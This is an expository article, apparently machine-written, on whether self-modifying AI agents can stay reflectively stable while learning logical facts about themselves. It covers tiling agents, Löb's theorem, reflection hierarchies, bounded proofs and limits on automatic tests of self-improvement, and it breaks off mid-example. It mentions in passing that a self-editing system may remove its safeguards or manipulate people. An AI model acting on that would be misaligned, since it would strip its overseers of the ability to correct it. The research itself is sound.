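# Can a decision procedure be both reflectively stable and able to learn logical facts about itself?

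## What does it mean to be reflectively stable and to learn logical facts about oneself?

A decision procedure is a rule, possibly a computer program, that turns what an agent knows and wants into an action. Some agents can change the rule itself, by rewriting their own code or by building another agent to act in their place. Such an agent is reflectively stable if it would choose to keep its own way of deciding. The question of whether it can be stable and still learn from its own thinking involves decision theory, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence. Philosophers and statisticians have known since about 1950 that probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about mathematics. More recently, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) formalized reflective stability in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, using a model of agents that approve the building of near-copies of themselves.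 Much of the later work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

A small example shows both halves at once. Take a program that works the sluice gates of a reservoir. Its disk also holds the source code of a second program, which searches further ahead, and a single command would put that second program in charge for good. Call the first program the controller and the second the replacement. The controller can find out what the replacement would do at a given water level by running it. But one run takes ten minutes, there are thousands of combinations of level, inflow and forecast to try, and the controller has to decide by evening. So at the moment of choice it has the complete text of the replacement and is still computing what that text does. (Words like "know" and "want" are shorthand when said of a program. It knows what it has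 stored or derived, and it wants whatever its code ranks highest.)

One reasonable demand on the controller is that it keep its way of deciding. Engineers who spend a year checking it gain little if its first act is to install a different kind of decision procedure. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give this as the safety reason for studying such agents, since a safeguard does little good if the system will be motivated to remove it by editing itself or manipulating people. They also give a reason unrelated to safety, which is that a decision theory that recommends switching to another is, in a sense, inconsistent.

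The controller should also use what it works out, such as a discovery at noon that the replacement would empty the reservoir in a drought. Nearly any reasoner should do the same, because most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty about what a known rule implies, as MIRI's *New report* (2015) on reasoning under logical uncertainty observed.

### Keeping one's own way of deciding

A successor is a later version of an agent, or another agent it builds, that will act in its place. Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own later decision-making, and it requires no special "edit" command. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that an agent can in principle get at its own source code if it is part of the environment it acts on and has sufficiently versatile actuators, such as arms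 and fingers. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that such an agent's future self is also part of its environment, and they see no deep difference between an agent building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals from changing.

An agent is reflectively consistent if it can approve of building an agent that decides as it does. Reflective stability is stricter. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given the choice, it will build *only* successors that think similarly in that regard.

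His example of the gap is the expected-utility satisficer. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer accepts any action that reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. If the satisficer expects a copy of itself to achieve 12, building the copy meets the threshold, so the satisficer is reflectively consistent. If it expects a maximizer to achieve 15, building the maximizer also meets the threshold, and nothing in the rule favours the copy. The maximizer won't use the threshold, so the satisficer's disposition to stop at "good enough" can disappear in a single step that its own rule permits.

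Some procedures fail even the weaker condition. Causal decision theory tells an agent to judge an action by what it would cause. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box or also take an open box that contains money. A reliable predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. Because the predictor has already acted, an agent following causal decision theory takes both boxes. But if the same agent were offered a rewrite before the prediction, it would want to become an agent that leaves the open box, because the rewrite would cause the predictor to fill the closed one. Demski and colleagues cite this as a case where the theory fails to endorse itself.

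The definition says "in the regard at issue" because an agent can be stable in one respect and not in another. A program whose only goal is to make paperclips will build only programs with that same goal, so its goal is stable, but it would replace its search routine with a faster one. Stability is also not necessarily good, since a stable agent with a terrible goal keeps that goal. People who work on AI safety tend to treat reflective stability as a design problem. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe the problem as finding alignment mechanisms that an AI would leave switched on if it could disable them. They add that the language models of the time did not obviously have this problem, and that researchers therefore disagree about whether anyone will need to solve it.

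Researchers say that a property *tiles* when every agent in a line of successors chooses to preserve it, so that it repeats down the line like a tile across a floor. Demski and colleagues define this precisely by dividing an agent into agent-moments, one for each decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify it. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could violate those properties. A claim that something tiles means little until one knows which modifications the agent could have made, because every agent trusts every other relative to an empty list of modifications.

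A desirable property also doesn't usually tile alone. A rule against emptying the reservoir may survive only because the controller also forecasts inflow accurately, and then the accuracy has to persist too. So researchers mostly ask whether a whole design tiles. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this research, says a design is in some sense "no good" if an agent built to it would turn itself into something that no longer fits the design, and most existing decision theories fail this test.

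### Facts that thinking alone can settle

A logical fact is a truth that proof or computation settles without observation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how logical and empirical uncertainty differ, using a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the algorithm may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and thinking cannot remove it. But if the machine computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the same person may be unsure only because they have not done the calculation, which they could do in a closed room with a pencil. This uncertainty is logical, because it comes from limited computation. For the controller, tomorrow's rainfall is an empirical fact, while what the replacement does at a given level with a given forecast is a logical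 fact.

The controller is itself a computation, so there are logical facts about it that it has not learned. Its decision this evening is the output of a particular program on particular inputs, which is as determinate as a digit of π, but the controller ordinarily finds out what it is by finishing the decision. If it reasons by drawing proofs from axioms, whether those axioms are consistent is also a logical question, because a program that lists every proof in turn will either eventually print a contradiction or never print one. The accuracy of its probability estimates for logical claims is a logical fact too. Suppose it has assigned a probability of 70% to each of a thousand claims about what various programs output. Some definite number of those claims is true, but the controller may have had time to check only a dozen.

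Classical probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be in this situation. One of its laws is that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that it is. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because anything implies a logical truth, and the law gives

Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ).

The left side is 1, so Pr(φ) is also 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives the negation of φ probability 1. Either way the reasoner is certain and correct, so it can never hold the sensible opinion that the digit has about a one in ten chance of being a 7. This condition of knowing every consequence of one's beliefs is called logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

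The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can lead anyone who breaks them into a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. But Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Eells, observe that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. All finite reasoners lack some logical facts, so by this standard they are all irrational.

Many philosophers reply that omniscience is a fair requirement for an *ideally* rational person. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, calls this the most common strategy and argues that no interpretation of "ideally rational" makes it defensible. In any case, programs face a harder obstacle. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent, computably specified theory rich enough for arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided. Demski and Garrabrant derive from this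 that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with everything such a theory implies. A faster machine would not remove this limit, so a program's beliefs can at best approach the ideal over time.

The question arises only for agents that are not omniscient. An omniscient controller would not need to trust its replacement, because as soon as it had the source code it would know the replacement's response to every possible reading, and could approve or reject it on that basis. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that, under omniscience, knowing that one's future actions will be rational is the same as knowing which optimal policy one will follow. An omniscient controller would also have no logical facts left to learn, so a later self could not learn one and change course.

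It is less clear what should replace omniscience. The obvious stopgap is to start with provisional probabilities and update them on each new theorem, but Demski and Garrabrant report that the resulting beliefs swing wildly instead of settling. This happens because the provisional probabilities include no hypothesis that gets all the logic right. *Logical Induction* opens with a long list of standards that a better method might meet, several of which apply to the controller. If the controller knows that the replacement cannot both open and shut a gate, its probabilities for the two should sum to no more than 1 even before it runs the code. Claims with no known shortcut for checking them, such as those about very late digits of π, should get probabilities that match how often similar claims turn out true. A good reasoner working on a hard problem should also expect her later beliefs about it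 to be more accurate than her present ones, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust.

### Approving a program one cannot predict

By evening the controller has completed perhaps forty of the thousands of test runs it would need, so it would have to rely on general reasons to install the replacement. The standard example of such reasons comes from chess.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, regularly made moves that its programmers could not have predicted. If they could always have predicted its moves, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses this example to introduce an idea named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a character much smarter than himself. As the programmers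 made Deep Blue stronger, they became less able to predict its next move but could be more confident that it would win.

Another Arbital entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, makes this point more precise with an imaginary opponent. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves in every position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's predictions for any single move are then the same for both programs, yet the spectator expects Deep Blue to play superbly and RandomBlue to blunder. An odd-looking move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the spectator missed, while an odd-looking move by RandomBlue is probably bad. A logically omniscient spectator could not hold these different expectations, because their beliefs about single moves would fix their beliefs about the whole game.

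The Vingean principle is that an agent should be able to trust its successor on general grounds, without predicting its particular actions. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Vingean reflection, which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent that could foresee a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that formal models should respect the principle, and that the standard framework of expected utility maximization does not. In the models that do, the successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers. The controller can reason that *for every* gate setting, if the replacement chooses that setting, then it has first verified that the town stays dry. The controller doesn't need to predict which setting the replacement will choose at six o'clock.

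A reader commenting on Arbital's entry objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue by working through its program on paper, given enough years. That is true, so the principle concerns limited time and computing power, not anything mysterious about intelligence. The evening deadline limits the controller in the same way.

People often rely on this kind of trust. Demski and Garrabrant mention a driver who plans a route to an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual steps to a later self. The principle also applies to one's own next minute of thought. In an example from Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, a chess player who decides to think for another minute cannot foresee what she will think, but she would not bother if she believed her thoughts would be aimed at losing.

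### Theories that can mention their own proofs

The strictest general ground for approving a program is a proof that it will behave well. The computer scientist Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying systems should have to attach a proof to each modification. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would ever act on proofs alone, but considered proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

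A *formal theory* consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a machine can check it line by line. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. The expression PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves the sentence φ.

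A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if all its theorems are true. Soundness implies consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still have false theorems. For example, if a program runs forever but PA cannot prove that it does, then adding the axiom "this program eventually halts" to PA creates no contradiction, even though the axiom is false. This matters for an agent that acts on its theorems, because a controller using a consistent theory might still prove that the floodgate will eventually open when it never will.

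PA can describe proofs and programs once we code them as numbers. We assign a number to each symbol of the language and combine these so that each sentence, and each list of sentences, gets its own number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and "the number *n* codes a proof of the sentence with number *m*" becomes a statement of arithmetic. We can code the steps of a running program in the same way, so "the replacement opens gate 3 on this input" is also a sentence of PA. If the program does halt with that output, PA can prove it.

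Logicians use the provability predicate □ to write □φ, read "φ is provable", for the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of φ". PA ⊢ φ is a statement about PA from outside, while □φ is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may or may not be able to prove. If PA proves φ, then it also proves □φ, since it can check the proof. The sentence ¬□(0 = 1) expresses consistency. Soundness, the claim that everything provable is true, takes more than one sentence, because no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A theory therefore has to express its own soundness one case at a time, in the form □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ).

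To install the replacement on general grounds, the controller has to accept conclusions that neither program has reached yet. This requires statements of the form "if this is provable, then it is true", and Löb's theorem limits which of these a theory can prove about its own proofs. The replacement may also learn a logical fact that the controller did not have, and act on it in a way that the controller would have ruled out beforehand.

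## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not prove its own reasoning sound?

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) was the first such limit. It shows that a consistent theory containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem concerns formal provability, which is always relative to a particular system. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□(0 = 1), although a stronger theory may.

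An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. So, as the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out, a theory's proof of its own consistency would give nobody a reason to believe in it, and lacking such a proof seems a small loss. But an agent that relies on proofs needs much more than consistency, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving most of what it needs.

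In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts how Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result. Let T be PA or a theory that extends it, and let □ stand for provability in T. Then for any sentence φ,

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Henkin's sentence H is constructed so that PA proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem PA therefore proves H. The sentences □φ → φ, taken together for every φ, express T's soundness. But T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, in which case the conditional is trivial because anything implies a theorem, so a consistent T cannot prove all of these sentences.

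*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time, as an example. If PA proved that the hypothesis is true if it is provable in PA, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. A mathematician might have thought the first proof harmless.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

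The proof uses three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ, as already noted for PA.
2. T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Anyone who joins a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ gets a proof of χ, and T can verify that this always works.
3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the first condition carried out inside T. For PA the details take about a dozen tedious pages.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, which gives us sentences that refer to themselves. For any formula F(x), there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to F applied to ψ's own code number. We construct ψ using a function s that takes the code of a formula with one blank and returns the code of the sentence formed by filling the blank with the formula's own code. A program can compute s, so we can represent s in T. Let β(x) be the formula F(s(x)), and let ψ be β with β's own code in the blank. Applying s to the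 code of β gives the code of ψ, so ψ amounts to F applied to its own code.

Löb's proof adapts Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its first half, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", and assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then each of the following lines is a theorem of T.

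1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by the first condition.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by the second condition again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by the third condition.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □ψ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □ψ, from line 9 by the first condition.
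11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any φ. In Curry's argument we can always infer φ from "φ is true", but in T we need line 7 to infer φ from □φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is the contradiction 0 = 1. T refutes 0 = 1, so in T the consistency sentence ¬□(0 = 1) is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

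### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* takes an action only if it has proved in a theory T that the action achieves the agent's goal. Building another agent counts as an action, so it requires the same kind of proof.

Suppose the reservoir controller works this way, its goal is to keep the town dry, and the replacement uses the same theory and rule. For each gate setting b, let S(b) be the sentence "if the replacement chooses b, the town stays dry". If the replacement finds no proof for any setting, it leaves the gates alone, which the controller has already proved is harmless. The controller then tries to reason as follows.

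1. For every b, if the replacement chooses b, then □S(b). The controller gets this from the replacement's code, in which the gate motors run only after a proof checker has accepted a proof of S(b).
2. For every b, if □S(b), then S(b).
3. So for every b, if the replacement chooses b, then S(b) is true and the town stays dry.
4. The replacement either chooses some b or leaves the gates alone, so installing it keeps the town dry.

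Step 2 relies on the principle that whatever the replacement proves is true, but the controller cannot prove this principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(b) → S(b) only for settings for which T also proves S(b). Since step 2 covers every setting, T would have to prove S(b) even for a setting that floods the town. S(b) is true for such a setting only if the replacement never chooses it, so the controller would have to work out the replacement's choice in advance.

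This is the Löbian obstacle. The rule blocks the most ordinary change available, which is to hand over to a program that reasons in the same way, even if that program is a flawless, exact copy of the controller. This is more serious than the familiar problem that a rule demanding proof will block some safe changes because nobody can prove them safe, which an engineer could accept.

The missing principle cannot be added as an axiom either. Let T\* be T together with □φ → φ for every φ, where □ now stands for provability in T\* itself. (The diagonal lemma lets axioms refer to the whole theory containing them.) One of the new axioms is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem T\* proves 0 = 1. It therefore proves everything, and a controller that acted on its theorems could approve any replacement, including one that opens every gate. If T is sound and the new axioms refer only to proofs in T,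 no contradiction follows, but the axioms then cover only successors that use the weaker theory T.

### Changing what counts as permission to act

If the theory has to stay as it is, perhaps the agent's rule for acting could be looser. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, examines this with a simpler example. A machine may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the machine's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine has then established □A, that A is provable, but it can't infer A from this. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it has already established that the proof exists. The same problem arises without an assistant if the proof of A is astronomically long but a short argument shows that it exists.

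Letting the machine act on □A whenever it may act on A solves the problem for the assistant and the very long proof, but Weaver gives two cases that it misses. In one, the machine proves "A or □A" without proving either half, so the rule doesn't let it act, even though either half would permit the action.

In the other case, the machine needs to establish that A(n) holds for every number n, but it has proved only that every instance is provable. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". T can prove that every instance is provable. If n codes no such proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so T proves A(n). If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T could then conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would have proved its own consistency.

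A more generous rule permits too much. Suppose we define an action as acceptable if it is safe or *provably acceptable*. The definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate. For any action, T then proves "if this action is provably acceptable, it is acceptable", because this follows from the second condition in the definition. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves each action acceptable, whether or not it is safe.

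### What the obstacle assumes

The argument against the controller rests on four premises, and many of the later proposals work by giving up one of them.

- The agent acts only on proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.
- The successor uses the same theory as the agent. One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own repairs gives each successor a different theory.
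- The agent approves the successor without simulating it, as the Vingean principle demands.
- "Provable" has its standard meaning, so that □ satisfies the three derivability conditions and obeys Löb's theorem. Weaver instead uses a predicate for what a reasoner may rationally assert, with different axioms.

### Limits on the length of proofs

Another response is that the problem arises only for unlimited proof searches, which no real machine performs. Suppose the replacement considers only proofs of at most k symbols, and let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". The response is correct for a fixed k and a fixed φ. A program can check every text of at most k symbols. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and if none is, T proves ¬□ₖφ. Either way, T proves □ₖφ → φ.

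Such a guarantee is difficult to obtain because its proof can be very long. The straightforward proof checks every text of up to k symbols, and the number of texts grows exponentially with k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that a theory can prove that a particular search has failed, but that this proof need not fit within the search's own limit. So a controller with the same limit as its replacement cannot rely on the guarantee fitting within that limit. A short argument that covers every limit at once would serve it better.

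Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows what such an argument would commit the controller to. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, for instance that a replacement with limit k keeps the town dry. Then:

if T ⊢ for all k, □ₖp(k) → p(k), then for some number m, T ⊢ for all k > m, p(k).

If T proves in general that bounded proofs of p can be relied on, then T also proves p itself for all limits above some threshold. When p(k) is 0 = 1, such a proof would make T inconsistent.

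The proof is the eleven-line argument with a length limit on every □. The self-referential sentence becomes ψ(k), equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g(k) is well below k. Each step makes the proofs a little longer, because writing down the number k takes about log k symbols and encoding one proof inside another takes more. These additions exceed the limit when k is small but fit within it once k passes the threshold. Critch allows limits other than k, provided they grow fast enough, and expects that any limit growing faster than log k would be enough in practical theorem provers.

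The theorem also has consequences for programs that run and halt. Critch's example, FairBot, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. One would expect them to defect, because each seems to need a proof that the other cooperates before it can cooperate itself. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

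For large k the two programs cooperate. The code guarantees that they cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they will, and the bounded theorem turns this conditional into a proof that they cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since confirmed the result with Lean, a program that checks proofs. Löb's theorem still determines what the programs do when proof length is limited.

### A limit on every automatic test

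A controller that relies on some other test instead of proof, such as a battery of simulations or a trained reviewer, faces a separate limit. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) establish this limit in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, and it comes from computability, not from what a theory can prove about itself. Their test may be any program that takes the current program p and a candidate q and always halts with "accept" or "reject". Under their very simple measure of quality, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than p. They show that no such test accepts every improvement and rejects every other candidate.

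To see why, let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q be a program that does the following on input 0:

1. Run the test on the pair (p, q).
2. If the test accepts q, output 0.
3. If the test rejects q, output 1.

To run the test on itself, q needs access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem provides this, because for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. The test always halts, so q halts too. If the test accepts q, then q scores 0, and the test has accepted a program that is no improvement. If the test rejects q, then q scores 1, and the test has rejected a real improvement. A replacement controller built this way would contain a copy of the current controller's test, and would flood the town if the test approved it and keep the town dry if it did not.

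Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a test that judges one candidate at a time, this result is close to Rice's classical theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. But their method explicitly constructs a candidate that the test misjudges, and it also applies to a task that looks easier, in which the controller only has to pick one improvement from a list, if the list contains any. The controller may even read the code of the program that generates the list. That program can include one candidate that outputs 0 if the controller picks it and 1 if the controller doesn't, and fill the rest of the list with copies of p. The controller then either picks a candidate that is not an improvement or misses the only improvement.

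Randomness doesn't help either. If a test tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time, an ordinary program can run it on every possible sequence of tosses and return the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect test without coins, which is impossible. Hiding the test from whoever writes the candidates makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. Moser and colleagues exempt tests that consult a human, because a human is not a program that always halts. That exemption holds only if no such program could reproduce the human's verdicts.

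A test can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A more useful test accepts a change only if it comes with a proof of improvement in a fixed sound theory. This test never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list every pair (p, q) for which the theory proves that q is better than p, but no program can list every pair for which q is in fact better, because that would require recognizing every p that runs forever. If the test missed only finitely many improvements, a program could produce that complete list by adding the missing pairs to the provable ones.

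Limits on running time remove this obstacle, although they did not remove the Löbian one. Suppose that a candidate counts as successful only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, and that the controller considers a fixed number of candidates, each of which the generator must also produce within a fixed time. The controller can then run them all and pick the first that beats p. If none of them does, it picks none. The self-referential candidate fails because it has to run the controller's whole procedure inside itself, which takes longer than the time allowed.

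What the controller gets back is a guarantee about the timed score, and the true score can move the other way. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs in which every change passes the timed test and makes the program worse. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

| Round | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
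| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each round trades two slow correct answers for one fast correct answer and one wrong answer. None of these programs refers to the test or to itself, and the loss can happen without anyone trying to cheat. A longer time limit would reveal the loss because the slow answers would then count, so Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the source of the proposals adapted to the schedule of those longer tests.

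## Can an agent trust a successor by changing the theory each one uses?

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving its own soundness, but a theory can still prove the soundness of a weaker one. The simplest fix is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's. Let T₀ be PA, and let □ₙ stand for provability in Tₙ. Let T₁ be T₀ together with every sentence □₀φ → φ, and let T₂ be T₁ together with every sentence □₁φ → φ. In the full version, φ may contain a variable, so that one axiom covers every gate setting. Suppose the reservoir controller uses T₂, its replacement uses T₁, and the replacement will later hand over to a third program that uses T₀.

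1. When both programs used the same theory, the controller could not get from "the replacement has proved that b is safe" to "b is safe". T₂ has an axiom for this step when the proof is in T₁, so the controller can approve the replacement.
2. The replacement approves the third program in the same way, since T₁ has the matching axiom for T₀. The controller never has to examine the third program, because the replacement's proof that installing it is safe is a T₁ proof like any other.
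3. The third program uses PA, which has no such axiom. It cannot approve a fourth program on general grounds, even an exact copy of itself.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) builds the same ladder on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times. The theories are all consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

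Each successor can also prove less mathematics than the program it replaces. For example, T₁ can prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain rapidly growing sequences of numbers all eventually reach zero, but PA cannot. The replacement could therefore prove that a routine for computing such sequences always halts, but the third program could not.

### The ladder that Turing and Feferman climbed

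Logicians had studied the same ladder in the other direction. In 1939 Alan Turing started from one theory and repeatedly added a sentence expressing the consistency of everything so far, to see how much of Gödel's incompleteness this would remove. He continued past all the finite stages to a stage called ω, then to ω + 1 and beyond. He showed that for every true sentence of the form "every number passes this check", where a program can carry out the check, some theory at stage ω + 1 proves it. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that adding soundness instead of consistency reaches every truth of arithmetic.

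These results are less useful than they sound. A theory at an infinite stage has infinitely many axioms, so we need a rule for listing them. Turing's rule lists the usual consistency statements as long as the numbers examined so far pass the check. If a number fails, the rule adds an axiom stating that the theory itself is consistent, which makes the theory inconsistent. The theory one stage higher has an axiom stating that this theory is consistent, so it can prove that no number fails. But we would already need to know that no number fails to be sure that the rule defines a theory at stage ω.

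*Godel ad infinitum*, a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, explains that two formulas can define the same axioms and still give consistency statements that the theory cannot prove equivalent. This causes no trouble for PA or ZFC, whose axioms have a standard definition, but it matters when we repeat the step forever.

Turing and Feferman moved up the sequence of theories to prove more theorems, whereas an agent moves down it each time it hands over to a successor. Starting higher doesn't help much. An agent using T_ω, which combines all the theories Tₙ for finite n, has to pick a particular Tₙ for its successor, which leaves only n more handovers. An agent that starts at any higher stage also runs out of handovers eventually, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that label these stages) is finite.

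### A chain with no bottom

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper gets around this by numbering the theories upwards. Each Tₙ consists of PA and every sentence □ₙ₊₁φ → φ, so it proves the soundness of the theory *after* it. The definition is circular because each theory refers to the next and there is no last one. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies the definition.

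Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent", and reason in PA as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves E.
2. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves E, and in particular proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, by its axiom for φ = (0 = 1).
4. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is E.

PA has now proved "if E is provable, then E", so by Löb's theorem it proves E. Since PA is sound, E is true.

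The argument needs PA to establish step 3 for all n at once. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent this by adding a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC", and let the axioms of Tₙ be ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ). If ZFC is consistent, then ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each particular case because it only requires checking one number. So each Tₙ still proves that the next theory is sound. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent, so it can no longer establish step 3 for all n.

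With the guards in place, the theories are consistent, none is weaker than PA, and the handovers can continue forever. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) recounts that Albert Visser found a chain with the same property in 1988.

However, Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are unsound. Each of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent. To see why, suppose we add the statement H, "the guard holds for every n", to every theory in the chain. Each enlarged theory then proves that the next *unenlarged* theory is sound. A sound theory cannot refute H if H is true, so the enlarged theory also proves that the next enlarged theory is consistent. With H as an axiom, the guard no longer blocks anything, and PA can verify all of this for every n at once. The argument about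 E then shows that all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. So each original Tₙ refutes H, which means it proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

A controller using T₀ could therefore approve a plan to open the floodgate as soon as a search through ZFC's proofs finds the contradiction.

### The button that never gets pressed

Fallenstein and Soares describe a simpler way for such trust to go wrong. An agent wants a certain button to be pressed and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it faces the same choice the next day with the same code. It presses unless it can prove that the button will get pressed anyway. If it trusts its later self's proofs, it can reason like this:

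1. Suppose I do nothing today.
2. Tomorrow I will either press the button or do nothing.
3. If I press it, the button gets pressed.
4. If I do nothing, I will have proved that the button gets pressed anyway. What I prove is true, so it does.
5. Either way the button gets pressed, so I can do nothing today.

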